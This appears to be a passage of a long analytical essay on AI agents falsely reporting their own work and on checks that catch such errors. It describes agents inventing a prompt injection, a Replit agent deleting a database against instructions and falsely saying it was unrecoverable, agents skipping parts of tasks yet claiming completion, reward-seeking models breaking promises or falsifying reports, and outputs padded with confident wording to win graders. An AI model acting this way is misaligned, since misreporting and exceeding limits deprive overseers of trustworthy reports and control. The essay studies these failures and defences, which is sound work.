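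Ten minutes into Sutter's talk, a collaborator asked about the edges, then asked again and pointed to the problem. The method was wrong, and so was everything that depended on it. The error embarrassed him publicly after weeks of work, although he thinks a couple of hours of proper testing would have caught it. He doesn't name the model or mention any reply from the agents.

This looks more like an undetected mistake than a false report. Nothing in the account suggests that the agents described steps they hadn't taken, so comparing their report with the transcript might not have exposed the error. Finding it took someone who knew how the edges of a survey should behave.

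### An invented attack, withdrawn and repeated

An agent can also contradict itself within minutes. In *When Your AI Pair Programmer Starts Making Sh\*t Up*, Huber describes a night in May 2026 when Claude Opus 4.8 was writing changes to his app and Codex was reviewing them. Claude merged a change that Codex had blocked, because it sent the merge command together with the command to read Codex's verdict. Claude was then supposed to write up the correction.

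Instead, it reported a prompt injection (text that someone plants in material an agent will read, to make the agent follow their instructions), but there had been no such text.

| Time | What Claude did |
|---|---|
| 02:37 | Wrote in the description of a change that an injection attempt had appeared while it was editing a documentation file |
| 02:39 | Searched for such text, found none and withdrew the claim before publishing it |
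| 02:51 | Told Huber that an injection attempt had appeared in a file of review results, and asked him how to proceed |
| 02:53 | Wrote, after Huber asked whether this was real, that it had invented the attack and that a search had found nothing |
| 03:01 | Noticed that it had invented the output of a command in a handover document, which Huber had told it to keep free of hallucinations |

The second claim came 14 minutes after the first and 12 minutes after the retraction. This time Claude said the attack was in a different file. Huber had chosen to investigate the attack before he asked whether it was real. He reports no lasting damage, only the attention he gave to a decision about an attack that never happened. Claude wrote this part of the account and extracted the quotations from its own transcript, so readers are relying partly on the agent that made the false claims.

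The model writes each new message from the text in its context. After a retraction, that text may still contain a detailed description of the attack as well as the sentence withdrawing it. Huber's session was also so long that the software had repeatedly compacted it, replacing older messages with a summary. A summary could keep the claim but omit the retraction, although the account doesn't show that this happened in those 12 minutes.

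Goedecke thinks, in *Do not yell at the language model*, that forcing a model to admit its mistakes is a bad idea. Pressure doesn't explain all of this episode, because Claude invented the attack and first withdrew it without any prompting. But the repetition came straight after Huber had asked whether Claude was OK and remarked on its many mistakes. A single case can't show whether the question made any difference.

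### What an admission is worth

An agent generates an admission of error in the same way it generated the claim it is withdrawing. Many people have written apologies after being accused of a mistake, and a model trained on such text can produce one whether or not the accusation is true. In *Chatbot apologies*, the philosophers Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz argue that these outputs have the linguistic form of an apology but echo what humans say.

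AI Weirdness' *ChatGPT will apologize for anything* demonstrates this with an invented conversation. The blogger told ChatGPT that it had once urged a start-up to hire a giraffe as its chief executive, and ChatGPT apologised for the advice. Schwartz noticed a similar tendency in serious work. When he pressed Claude long enough, it gave him the answer he seemed to want, even without justification.

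The value of an admission therefore depends on how often the agent would make one if it had done nothing wrong. Suppose the company from the support-message example thinks there is a 50% chance that its agent never removed the duplicate messages. It accuses the agent, which confesses. If the agent would confess to 95% of true accusations and 60% of false ones, the probability that it skipped the step rises only to

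0.95 / (0.95 + 0.60) = 61%

These percentages are invented, but the same reasoning applies to any agent that often gives in to false accusations. Counting the duplicates left in the data would be far better evidence, and the company wouldn't need to ask the agent anything.

Some admissions include details that a person can check. Anyone with the code can confirm Claude's account of the correction factor, which multiplies by 1 and so has no effect. Claude's admission to Huber is believable because the search it reported can be repeated. The words "I cheated" or "I invented it" add little to such evidence.

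An admission can also be partly right and partly wrong. In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an app with an agent from Replit, a programming-tools company. The agent wiped his database after he had told it not to change anything. According to Hackaday's *Vibe Coding Goes Wrong As AI Wipes Entire Database* (2025), the agent first reported that the database appeared empty and that something must have cleared the data. It later admitted that it had violated his instruction not to make changes without permission.

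That admission was accurate, but the agent also falsely told Lemkin that the data could not be restored. Vanlightly's *Remediation* recounts that Lemkin tried a rollback anyway and recovered the data. Hackaday had meanwhile reported as fact that no rollback was possible. If Lemkin had trusted the agent because it seemed so frank about its misconduct, he would have lost a database that he could have recovered.

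Even an accurate admission doesn't show why the error occurred. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite earlier research that found a model's stated reasoning need not reflect the process that produced its answer. In Huber's case, Claude's own diagnosis was that when a command returned nothing, its instinct had been to send more commands, which increased the confusion.

The harness may also have contributed. yurukusa (2026), a heavy user of Claude Code who collects other users' reports, links invented tool results to a fault in how the harness handles commands sent in parallel. If it cancels some of them, they leave empty results, and the model may then make up the missing output. This would fit Claude's remark about commands that returned nothing, but nobody has tested whether it happened to Huber. Asking the agent would not settle the matter, because an empty result doesn't show what went wrong in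 the harness.

### Explanations that the agent's data contradict

The contradictions so far concern what an agent did, but an agent can also do the work properly, get a result that looks right, and then give an explanation that its own data refute. Eulig (2026) studied this in *Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, using a simulated light detector embedded in ice. Muons and electrons both produce light as they pass the detector, and the agent had to find out whether the arrival times of the photons, or light particles, reveal which of the two produced them.

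One measure that works is the share of photons that arrive almost immediately:

early share = photons that arrive within time *W* of the first one / all photons

With *W* at one nanosecond, this share is clearly larger for muons. Three of the five agents that received no hints about what to measure used a slightly different definition, counting the photons in the first 20–25% of the time between each event's first and last photon.

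| Measure | Distance | Muons | Electrons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share within one nanosecond of the first photon | 10 m | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| Share in the first 20–25% of the event's duration | 10 m | 0.69 | 0.92 |
| Share in the first 20–25% of the event's duration | 25 m | 0.51 | 0.51 |

At 10 metres the agents' measure separates the particles well. The agents said this was because light from electrons arrives in a sharper initial burst, but the first row shows the opposite. The measure works at this distance because an electron event produces about eight times as many photons, so a few are likely to arrive very late and stretch the event. If the last photon arrives after 100 nanoseconds, the first quarter lasts 25 nanoseconds and captures nearly all the light, compared with a first quarter of only five nanoseconds if the last photon arrives after 20. At 25 metres both particles produce about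 four photons, and the difference disappears.

Eulig found seven such cases in 28 runs, four in 20 runs with Claude Opus 4.6 and three in eight with two Gemini 2.5 models. The three agents in the example had the data to refute their explanation, but they never calculated the figures in the first row and so had not seen the contradiction. The other four cases are more damning because the contradiction was in a table that the agent itself had produced.

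An agent that corrects a user's error may still miss the same kind of error in its own argument, as one of those four agents did. Eulig had given it background that falsely stated that electrons have the larger early share. The agent calculated the shares and rejected the statement, as did all four others that received it. It then chose a different measure, the spread of the arrival times, and claimed that light from muons has a natural spread of 10–15 nanoseconds, although its own table gave 6.73 at 10 metres.

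Such a case would pass most of the checks described so far, because the reported numbers can all be genuine. The harm comes when someone relies on the explanation in new conditions. Suppose the company's agent reports that the classifier improved because it handles long messages better, but the agent's own breakdown shows that the entire gain came from short ones. The company might then use the classifier for long complaints, where it is no better than before.

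Eulig tested each explanation by using it to predict the result at a distance that the agent had not used to support it. This exposed the four cases with a contradiction in the agent's table. Exposing the other three required calculating the correct measure, which is possible only if someone already knows what it is. Eulig designed both tests after identifying the cases, so their perfect score doesn't show how well they would work on new ones. Eulig also labelled all the runs alone, and they come from a single simulation. He therefore claims only that the failure exists, not that a quarter of all explanations are wrong.

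Agents sometimes state the problem and carry on anyway. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) removed the evidence behind the expected answers to a benchmark's questions. In 35% of the runs without this evidence, the agent reported that the data were not enough to answer the question, but in 84% of those runs it still gave the expected answer. It may have known the answer from its training, which is not a fault in itself, but a user who reads only the answer would assume it came from the data.

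### Third out of 3,000

These accounts can't show how often such errors happen. People rarely write about an uneventful week with an agent, and they can't write about errors they never discovered. Sutter's project might have appeared as a success story if his collaborator had kept quiet. Carter's *Claude Code Is a Horrible Scientist*, which Claude also wrote, presents 43 post-mortems from nine months of work that included trading research, but calculating a failure rate would also require the number of tasks that went well.

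Success stories have the same limitation, but they can show what someone did to keep errors under control. In *I Stopped Coding for 11 Weeks*, darragh, a competitor on the machine-learning contest site Kaggle, describes using Claude Code to build systems that translate 4,000-year-old Akkadian tablets into English. He and his teammate Raja Biswas came third out of about 3,000. Between January and March 2026 he wrote no code himself and ran 332 sessions, some of them for other projects, in which the agent made about 30,000 tool calls.

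When left to its own judgement, the agent often made confident, wrong choices. It picked a text-matching tool that was a hundred times slower than the alternative, and the rules it assumed for cleaning the text failed in unusual cases. Several kinds of checking limited the damage.

- At the start, darragh had the agent reproduce the published scores of other competitors' programs, which gave him known results to compare with.
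- Whenever he combined versions of a model, a fixed procedure evaluated the result and logged the score.
- A format check looked for incorrect markers where a tablet was broken and text was missing. Getting these markers right raised the team's score by two points and took it into the top 20.
- Gemini judged samples from new data sources without knowing where they came from.
- He read and audited the agent's work, and recorded lessons in an instruction file that grew to 681 lines.

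The contest provided a further check because the agent did not produce the score used for the ranking. If the agent had falsely reported a better model, the team would have found out when they submitted the model. Schwartz and Sutter had no such score and relied on someone who knew the subject well enough to see that a result was wrong.

The checking took a lot of work. In those 11 weeks darragh sent more than 10,000 messages, about 150 a day, and he writes that verification "was never free". He doesn't say how many false reports he caught, so we can't tell from the result whether the agent made unusually few or he caught the ones that mattered.

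## What explains false reports, and do newer models make fewer?

False reports may come from training. The Kaggle team could check its agent's claims against a score that the agent did not produce. When developers train a model, the grader often has less evidence, so the model may learn to produce work that only looks successful. A narrower version of this explanation is that graders give credit for confident wording. Agents may also lose track of what they did, or repeat false claims from subagents. The best way to test each explanation is to change the suspected cause and count the false reports again, but researchers have seldom done this.

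### Training that rewards apparent success

Developers train models partly through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The grader may be another language model or a program that runs tests.

Suppose an agent in training has built the support-message classifier without removing the duplicates. If it admits this, it gets 0.6 points. If it claims to have removed them, it gets 1 point, or nothing if the grader notices that the claim is false. When the grader notices a share *q* of such claims, a false claim earns 1 − *q* points on average, which is more than the admission earns whenever *q* is below 0.4. These numbers are invented, but training can encourage false reports in this way without anyone intending it. This also suggests that the problem should be worst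 on work that graders find hard to check.

Ryan Greenblatt describes this pattern in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, which draws mostly on his own use of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. He calls it "apparent-success-seeking" and mainly blames the way developers grade hard-to-check tasks. The agents tended to skip the trickier parts of large tasks, particularly those a program could not easily check, and then say they had finished. In a small research project that included reproducing a published finding about language models, Opus 4.5 often skipped substantial parts of the work without saying so.

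In another case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to restructure a program so that a user could interrupt it at various points. The agent wrote new versions of most functions, but the program still used the old ones. The existing tests passed because the code they tested had not changed. The agent called this an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility.

These are one person's experiences, not measurements, and he gives agents unusually difficult tasks that run for a long time without supervision. He often finds it hard to tell whether a model is cutting corners or can't do better. He hasn't seen Anthropic's models tell a direct and obviously intentional lie, and he suspects the behavior comes more from learned habits than from a deliberate plan.

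Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested part of the explanation by changing what a model believes its grader rewards. They took checkpoints (saved versions) of OpenAI's o3 from early and late in a reinforcement-learning run without safety training, and trained two copies of each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy's documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other's said the reverse. The documents never described how a model behaves, so the copies had no example to imitate.

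Each copy then received a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool. It could complete the task only by breaking that promise.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, grader believed to reward completion | Broke the promise, grader believed to reward honesty | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 2 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 68 |

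The odds are the chance of breaking the promise divided by the chance of keeping it. In the lower left cell, they are 0.87/0.13, or 6.7. The model's belief about the grader therefore affected how often it broke the promise far more late in training. Before the late checkpoint had seen any of the documents, its rate was already close to 87%, so by default it behaved much as it did when it believed that the grader wanted the task finished.

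A second task, in which the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified a regulatory report, gave a similar result. The researchers also tested purely stylistic choices, such as single or double quotation marks in code. In these tests, the late checkpoint followed the grader more than the early one did when the grader's preference conflicted with that of users, OpenAI's leadership or EU law. When the conflict did not involve the grader, little changed over training, so it is unlikely that the late checkpoint had simply become better at absorbing the documents.

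Højmark and colleagues also compared two models before and after Redwood Research trained them on coding tasks until they learned to pass the tests by editing the test files. Højmark's team measured how much more often a model used a coding style when the grader preferred it than when the grader preferred the alternative. After the training, this difference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. Rewarding a model for cheating on tests can thus make it more responsive to graders on matters unrelated to tests.

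These experiments are the best evidence that training contributes to the problem, but none of them counted false reports about a model's own work. They measured broken promises, falsified records and coding style, mostly on short tasks. The trend over training comes from a single run of a 2025 model. A direct test would train the same model twice, once with a grader that rewards admitting unfinished work and once without, and compare the reports.

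Developers have come somewhat closer to such a test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of one model, describes an experiment on the model's awareness of being graded. (A system card is a developer's report on a model's tests and risks at release.) Suppressing this awareness inside the model changed how Mythos 5 communicated in coding tasks and, according to Højmark and colleagues, also lowered its reward in training. The change in communication may not have made the model more honest, however. Anthropic also found that the model was less aware of graders in deployment than in training, so the effect on users may be smaller.

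*Claude Opus 4.8*, thezvi's commentary on an earlier model, notes that the model was more honest than Opus 4.7 but somewhat less resistant to planted instructions, probably because Anthropic had removed some training on adversarial situations to avoid dishonesty. If that is right, Anthropic itself regarded part of its training as a cause of dishonesty. But successive models usually differ in many ways, so the improvement can't be credited to that one change.

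### Graders that credit confident wording

If graders reward assurances of success, models should add more of them during training, even when the work gets no better. This happened to a model described in the Qwen Team's *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026). The model simulates the environments in which agents work, for example by predicting what a computer terminal would display after a given command. A language model scored each prediction from 1 to 5 on five criteria, including factual accuracy and consistency.

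During training, the simulator began to add phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated" to its predictions and to repeat key terms from the judge's instructions. Both changes raised its scores without making the predictions more accurate. A real terminal would not have displayed these assurances, so a careful comparison with the true output should have counted them as errors.

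The Qwen Team changed the grading in three ways:

- A program checked some predictions for correctness and supplied a tenth of the combined reward. Praise could not influence this part.
- The judge's instructions separated content with only one correct form from content that can vary. The first kind had to match exactly, so praise there earned nothing.
- The judge saw only the prediction itself, not the reasoning that preceded it.

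The team calls these measures effective, but its description of them includes no rates of self-praise from before and after. The simulator is also not a coding agent and was not reporting on its own work. The mechanism is still relevant to coding agents, because a language model may also grade their reports.

The same thing can happen when a model answers questions directly. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a model learned from a judge that scored its answers against a list of criteria. During training, the model increasingly claimed to have met the criteria even when the requested derivation or explanation was missing, and the judge sometimes gave these answers high scores. To measure the effect, the researchers flagged answers containing such claims and had a judge score them again. This time the judge had to ignore the claims themselves and quote the passage that satisfied each criterion. If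 the quotation was missing or was only a heading, the answer lost credit for that criterion.

This test changed the suspected cause only after training was over, so it can show how many points the claims had earned, but not whether a model trained with the stricter judge would make fewer of them. It probably also underestimates how much the claims inflated scores, because the researchers found them by searching for keywords and phrases, and any answer that made the same claim in other words kept its original score.

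Confident wording doesn't fool every grader. Yang and colleagues cite a test in which fixed, persuasive answers with no information about the task won less than 1% of comparisons judged by a version of GPT-4. Answers structured to manipulate the judge did much better. Confident wording probably helps most when it accompanies real but incomplete work, as in most of the coding sessions described earlier, because the judge then has something to give credit for.

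### Lost records and unchecked subagents

False claims of finished work mostly do not fit the explanation that the agent lost track of what it had done. If it had, it would make more errors in longer runs, make fewer when the whole record was still available, and be unable to correct itself when asked. *Into the Unknown* found no clear decline in honesty when the same agent's runs were longer. The files in OverclaimBench fitted within the models' context windows, yet the models often falsely claimed to have completed a full review. Greenblatt found that when he asked an agent whether it had followed all its instructions, it typically replied at once that it had not.

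The available context may still affect how much work an agent leaves undone. According to Greenblatt, Opus 4.5 often declared a task finished just before its context window of 200,000 tokens (word fragments) was full. Opus 4.6, with a million-token window, left tasks badly incomplete much less often, but it tended to stop at around 500,000 to 700,000 tokens. A lack of space does not easily explain stopping that early. Greenblatt suspects that in training, agents had failed tasks when they ran out of context, or had gained something by finishing early, which would again make the reward the underlying cause.

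Lost records better explain why agents report numbers from the wrong experiment. An agent that writes its paper after dozens of runs has to find one value among thousands, and it can pick the wrong one even without a favourable grader. Agents might make fewer such errors if the harness supplied the correct result with its label, but none of the studies described so far tested this by giving the same agent better and worse records.

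Delegation to subagents is the only possible cause that researchers have varied while counting misleading reports. When Smyth and colleagues required delegation, misleading reports became less common overall but more common among the reviews that remained incomplete. So delegation can conceal that a review is incomplete, but it is neither a general nor a necessary cause of false reports. The researchers note that Claude Opus 5 rarely seems to use subagents unless told to, yet it falsely claimed a complete review in 36 of its 100 runs in the main experiment, which gave no instructions about delegation.

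An agent may also know about a problem in another agent's work and not mention it prominently. Greenblatt had several agents work in parallel on raising a score, then asked another to combine their methods and describe the differences. One method got its high score through blatant cheating. The combining agent didn't point this out clearly, so Greenblatt wasted time tuning the result. When he asked about cheating, the agent identified it immediately, so a failure to check can't explain the omission.

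Greenblatt also noticed that agents sometimes instructed the subagents reviewing their work in ways that led to milder reviews. He tentatively attributes this to the same learned tendency to play down problems. If he is right, training and delegation overlap as explanations, because a harness with several agents creates more opportunities for that tendency to affect the work.

The best-supported explanation for false claims of finished work is training that rewards apparent success, although no experiment has tested this directly. Such training explains less about misattributed numbers, which can result from ordinary confusion.

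### What developers report about successive models

Anthropic's tests show large improvements on some measures. The figures in the table come from other writers' reports of the company's system cards. The impossible problems have no honest solution.

| Test | Earlier model | Later model | Date of the later figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dishonest summaries of coding work | Claude Sonnet 4.6: 65.2% | Claude Fable 5: 4.6% | June 2026 |
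| Reward hacking on impossible coding problems | Claude Opus 4.6: 45.0% | Claude Mythos Preview: 37.5% | April 2026 |
| The same, with an instruction not to hack | Claude Opus 4.6: 37.5% | Claude Mythos Preview: 20.0% | April 2026 |
| Reward hacking when operating a graphical interface, with such an instruction | Claude Opus 4.6: 31.6% | Claude Mythos Preview: 3.8% | April 2026 |

The first row is the most relevant because it concerns whether a report is true. It comes from Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), a company's guide to the system card, and should be read with some caution. The guide cites page 155 of the card, but the card's table of contents places the section on code summaries at page 153 and one on overconfidence at page 155. Sonnet is also a cheaper line than Fable, so some of the difference between the two models may come from model size rather than progress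 over time.

The other rows come from *Section 4a*, a summary of the card for Mythos Preview. They measure cheating, which is only weakly related to false reporting, as the comparison between CheatBench and *Into the Unknown* suggested. Greenblatt considers the 20% rate similar to those of prior models and somewhat alarming, given that Anthropic was presumably trying to reduce it. Compared with Opus 4.6 alone, the rate fell by nearly half.

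Later system cards don't show steady progress. In June 2026, Anthropic rated the overall behaviour of Mythos 5 as roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8 and slightly behind Mythos Preview. It also published examples of Mythos 5 falling short of human researchers. In one, the model said it had tested its work from end to end when it had not. In another, it reported a security problem based on a test it never ran. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, mentions no new worrying properties compared with Fable 5. But Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. It more often complied when an operator instructed it to assert something it knew to be false. A model could get worse in this respect while making fewer unprompted false reports.

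Comparing developers is harder still. Smyth and colleagues point out that Anthropic's cards for its Claude 5 models score "false completion claims", while OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours in coding traffic. A rate for either depends on the tasks, on what counts as a claim, and on whether the denominator is all sessions or only suspicious ones, so the similar names don't make the rates comparable. Neither can be compared with the measure Anthropic used earlier for Mythos Preview, which scored honesty in coding from 0 to 10.

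### Evidence from outside the developers

Outside tests were less favourable to some of the same models. Fable 5, which had a 4.6% rate of dishonest summaries, falsely claimed a complete review in 39 of 100 OverclaimBench runs. None of the papers Opus 4.8 wrote in *Into the Unknown* passed the integrity check, although its honesty had improved according to the commentary on its card. These results don't contradict the developer's figures, because summarising a coding session is a much shorter job than reporting on hundreds of files or a day of experiments, but they do show that a good score on a short test is weak evidence of how a model will perform on long work.

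Smyth and colleagues report that METR also documented agents that fabricated accomplishments or presented them misleadingly, and that it found more cheating on its hardest tasks. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had tested in the same harness, according to Højmark and colleagues. Better detection can raise that rate, and cheating isn't the same as false reporting, but the finding is still hard to reconcile with the idea that each new model behaves better than the last.

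The clearest sign of improvement comes from *Into the Unknown*, which gave all its agents the same problems and the same judge. Opus 5 did no better than Opus 4.8 on integrity, but Opus 5.5, released two months after Opus 5, passed 90% of the integrity items, compared with 60% for Opus 5. GPT-6 Astra also did better than GPT-5.6 Sol, although Astra was the judge. The papers written by both developers' newest models matched their records much more closely than most other models' papers did. Smyth and colleagues tested neither Opus 5.5 nor Astra, so it is unclear whether the improvement extends to claims about which files an agent has read.

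Recorded coding sessions seem to suggest the opposite, but the trend reported from them can't show whether newer models are more honest. Yang and colleagues cite Tang and colleagues' finding that misreported work has made up a growing share of the problems developers object to. That share can grow while the number of false reports falls. For example, developers might once have raised 800 problems in 1,000 sessions, 120 of them (15%) about false reports, and now raise 400 in the same number of sessions, 80 of them (20%) about false reports. The share would have risen even though the number of false reports fell by a third.

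### Better models, harder tasks

Users may also fail to notice an improvement because they give better models harder work. Suppose an older model reports falsely on 10% of easy tasks and 50% of hard ones, and a newer model on 5% and 30%. If one task in five was hard for the older model, its overall rate was

0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 50% = 18%

If seven in ten are hard for the newer model, its rate is

0.3 × 5% + 0.7 × 30% = 22.5%

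The newer model is more reliable on both kinds of task, but its user receives more false reports. A developer that reran its old test would see only the improvement.

One of Greenblatt's objections to the claims in system cards is that a fixed set of tests gradually stops covering the tasks that matter. In his experience, models misbehave most on tasks near the limit of their ability, and that limit moves with every release. He also thinks that developers may have tuned their models to the few measures they have, and that commercial incentives may make the cards too favourable. His own comparison may be biased the other way. He saw far more cheating from Opus 4.6 than from Opus 4.5, but he had started giving agents harder tasks at about the time Opus 4.6 appeared, and he acknowledges that this may be the main reason.

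A fair comparison would report each new model's results both on a fixed set of tasks and on tasks chosen to be as difficult for it as earlier tasks were for older models. The fixed set would show whether the model had improved, and the adjusted set would be closer to what demanding users experience.

Greenblatt expects progress even on the second measure. He gives about a 70% chance that the behaviour he describes will be greatly reduced within a year, on tasks as hard for the model as those he assigns now, and about a 45% chance that it will be almost eliminated. But he thinks similar behaviour will very likely persist on tasks where experts often disagree and no program can check the answer. Machine-learning engineering includes work that a program can check, such as whether all ten training runs finished, and work that usually takes an expert to judge, such as whether those runs answer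 the question.

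## Which checks catch these errors?

Telling agents not to take shortcuts had little effect in BaitBench, so users need ways to find errors after the work is done. A check can inspect the agent's answer, its transcript, its files or a fresh run of the experiment, and each reveals different errors.

### Reviewing the answer

The easiest check is to ask the model to review its own answer. KDnuggets' *I Asked ChatGPT to Analyze 3 Datasets* describes a small test with GPT-5.6 Terra. The author pasted the model's answers into clean sessions, attached the same data files, and asked the model to verify every number for a presentation to executives.

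| First answer | What the file shows | What the review did |
|---|---|---|
| 50 orders, 28 of them undelivered | 40 orders, 18 of them undelivered | Corrected both numbers |
| Delivery takes 2.6 days on average | Customers wait 6.09 days from order to delivery; 2.6 days is the time from dispatch | Approved the answer |
| Deliveries are getting faster | Most of the newest orders have not arrived, so only the quick ones have a delivery time | Approved the answer |
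| Height makes little difference to winning a medal | Height is missing for 226 of 352 rows | Overlooked the gap, invented an average height and reversed the conclusion |

The review approved the trend right after counting the 18 undelivered orders that had caused it. The agent ran no code in the session where it made up the average height.

Two reviews are too few to establish a rate, but in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured the same problem in ten agents on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks with automatic graders. Language models marked the point in each transcript where the agent first had a complete solution. The researchers then replayed the commands up to that point in a fresh environment, graded the solution, and compared the grade with the result of the agent's own checks.

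The agents checked their work in 99.5% of cases but detected only 61% of the wrong solutions. When they reported an error, they were right 93% of the time, but they repaired only about half of the errors they correctly detected. Of the solutions that passed the agents' own checks, 52% were correct, compared with roughly 31% of all first solutions, a figure implied by the published rates.

Checking was still worthwhile, because the success rate rose by an average of 25 points between the first complete solution and the final one. But an agent's claim that its work passed its own checks is weak evidence that the work is correct.

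Having a model review code in a fresh session removes one source of error. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models rate the correctness of their own software fixes. In a new conversation, the ratings separated working from faulty fixes almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.99. When the model gave its rating in the same reply as the fix, the AUC fell to 0.89. Telling a model that it had written the code was not enough to cause this bias. However, the KDnuggets reviews already used fresh sessions, so this check does not guarantee a reliable review.

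A separate reviewer that can run its own tests works better than asking the agent to recheck its own work. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu et al., 2026) compared 17 ways of organising checks across seven coding models. Asking the agent to recheck its work before finishing raised the success rate on Terminal-Bench by 0.7 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the wording and timing. Refusing to accept the agent's first attempt to finish added 60–76% to the cost. A separate reviewer, using a cheaper model and starting in a fresh context, raised the success rate by 5.9 to 9.5 points and added 13–25% to the cost.

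In one task, an agent had to translate a COBOL program into Python, and its version passed the agent's own tests. The critic tried a calculation with a negative result and found that the Python version wrote a minus sign, which the original would have left out. The agent then fixed the error. These gains are in the correctness of the work, and the study did not measure whether the agents' reports became more accurate.

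Reviewers also reject correct answers. In a pilot with 100 olympiad problems, *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (Tanveer, 2026) found that a model reviewing itself rejected 18 of its 52 correct solutions, while a reviewer from another developer rejected one. The model changed its answer in only three of the 18 cases, each time for the worse. Self-review does not always do this damage. *Review Rarely Beats the Stronger Model* (2026) reported that models reviewing themselves kept 467 of 468 correct maths answers. But in *Vestrum* (2026), an automatic check rewrote 82 of 120 answers, repairing five and breaking nine. Counting the errors a reviewer flags can therefore overstate its usefulness.

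An agent may also skip the review. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a run in which GLM-5.2 had to name the weakest point of its work but submitted "To be filled in Stage F".

### Comparing the report with the transcript

Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector to compare each claim in a report with the record of the work. It runs on GPT-6 Astra.

1. FaithDetector receives the complete report and the relevant part of the transcript before it. The researchers withhold everything that came later, such as a user's objection.
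2. It identifies the claims that the records could confirm or contradict.
3. It compares each claim with the records. The four categories of unfaithful claim from the recorded coding sessions guide this step. For example, it considers whether a passing test really covered the version named in the report.
4. It labels each claim faithful or unfaithful, and quotes the evidence.

The researchers tested it on 2,356 labelled claims from 409 of their sampled reports. For comparison, they gave GPT-6 Astra the same material with a plain request to find unfaithful claims. The counts below are approximate because they are calculated from the published percentages.

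| | FaithDetector | Plain request |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims found, of about 480 | 417 | 287 |
| Unfaithful claims missed | 63 | 193 |
| Faithful claims wrongly flagged, of about 1,876 | 42 | 78 |
| Macro-F1 | 93.06% | 80.42% |

Macro-F1 combines two kinds of accuracy. Precision is the share of claims given a label that deserve it, and recall is the share of claims deserving the label that receive it. The F1 score for that label is

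F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

On the "unfaithful" label, FaithDetector had 90.9% precision and 87.0% recall, for an F1 of 88.9%. Its F1 on the "faithful" label was 97.2%. Macro-F1 is the average of the two F1 scores, so the rarer label counts as much as the common one. A detector that never flagged anything would label about 80% of these claims correctly, but its macro-F1 would be about 44%.

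For instance, FaithDetector caught the false claim about "infinite scroll" from the coding sessions, which the plain request missed. In one of its false alarms, it flagged an agent's report that an installation command had created a certain file. The command normally creates that file, but the agent had not confirmed that it did.

The test does not show how much of the 13-point gain comes from the four categories, because the two methods also differed in other ways. Yang and colleagues warn that training an agent to satisfy such a detector could teach the agent to evade it. FaithDetector requires a large model to read the transcript for every report, and it can only assess what the report claims and what the transcript records. Like the provenance checker, it would accept the leaky classifier's 76%.

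### Requiring evidence in files

A program can also reject a claim unless it finds the files that should exist if the claim is true. *Evidence-Bound Autonomous Research (EviBound)* (Chen, 2025) applied two such checks, called gates, to an agent's work.

At the first gate, before the experiment, the agent must submit a plan that names the run, the files it will produce and the metrics it will record. Three agents must approve the plan, and they reject placeholders such as "TBD". After the experiment, the second gate queries MLflow, which records experiments, to check that the named run exists, has finished and has produced all the required files. It compares metrics with an allowed range only if the plan requires it. If the work fails either gate, the agent can usually correct it and try again.

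Chen tested three arrangements on eight small tasks, such as training an image model. All used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024.

| Arrangement | Tasks with verified evidence | Remaining tasks | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts asking the agent to criticise its own work | 0 of 8 | The agent claimed success on all eight | 24 minutes |
| Second gate only | 5 or 6 of 8 (the paper gives both) | The gate rejected two | 28 minutes |
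| Both gates | 7 of 8 | The first gate blocked one | 26 minutes |

Requiring evidence clearly changed what the agent recorded, and the agent with both gates took only about 8% longer than the one with prompts alone. But logging was optional for the prompt-only agent, so the zero in the first row means that none of its claims had the required evidence. It may still have done some of the work.

The paper also overstates the need for the first gate. Chen counts the two rejected tasks in the second row as false claims, although the gate had stopped both. The first gate mainly caught faulty plans so that the agent could correct them before running anything. It also blocked a task that the second gate alone had verified. Chen argues that one run per task is enough because a record either exists or doesn't, but an agent might log its work properly on one attempt but not on the next.

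An agent could pass both gates with a false number by typing it into the metrics file. The training script or the harness should therefore write the results where the agent cannot edit them. Even then, someone has to match each number to the right result, as the provenance checker does.

Simple searches can catch some false claims about code. *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation* (2026) re-examined ten fixes that agents had declared successful, searching for each named piece of code and a place where the program used it. Forty percent of the claims about code failed. In two cases the fix was missing from the file the agent had named, and the search could not show whether the agent had changed the wrong file or only given the wrong file name.

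### Recording every run

Evidence for one run doesn't show how many other runs the agent discarded. Luo and colleagues found that AI Scientist-v2 and Agent Laboratory let test scores influence their choices. They want journals and conferences to require complete logs and code with every AI-generated paper. Their results for individual faults show how much the logs and code would help a language model audit these papers.

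| Fault | Found from the paper alone | Found with logs and code | False alarms, paper alone | False alarms with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked test data | 47% | 83% | 56% | 22% |
| Choosing results by their test scores | 32% | 67% | 25% | 27% |

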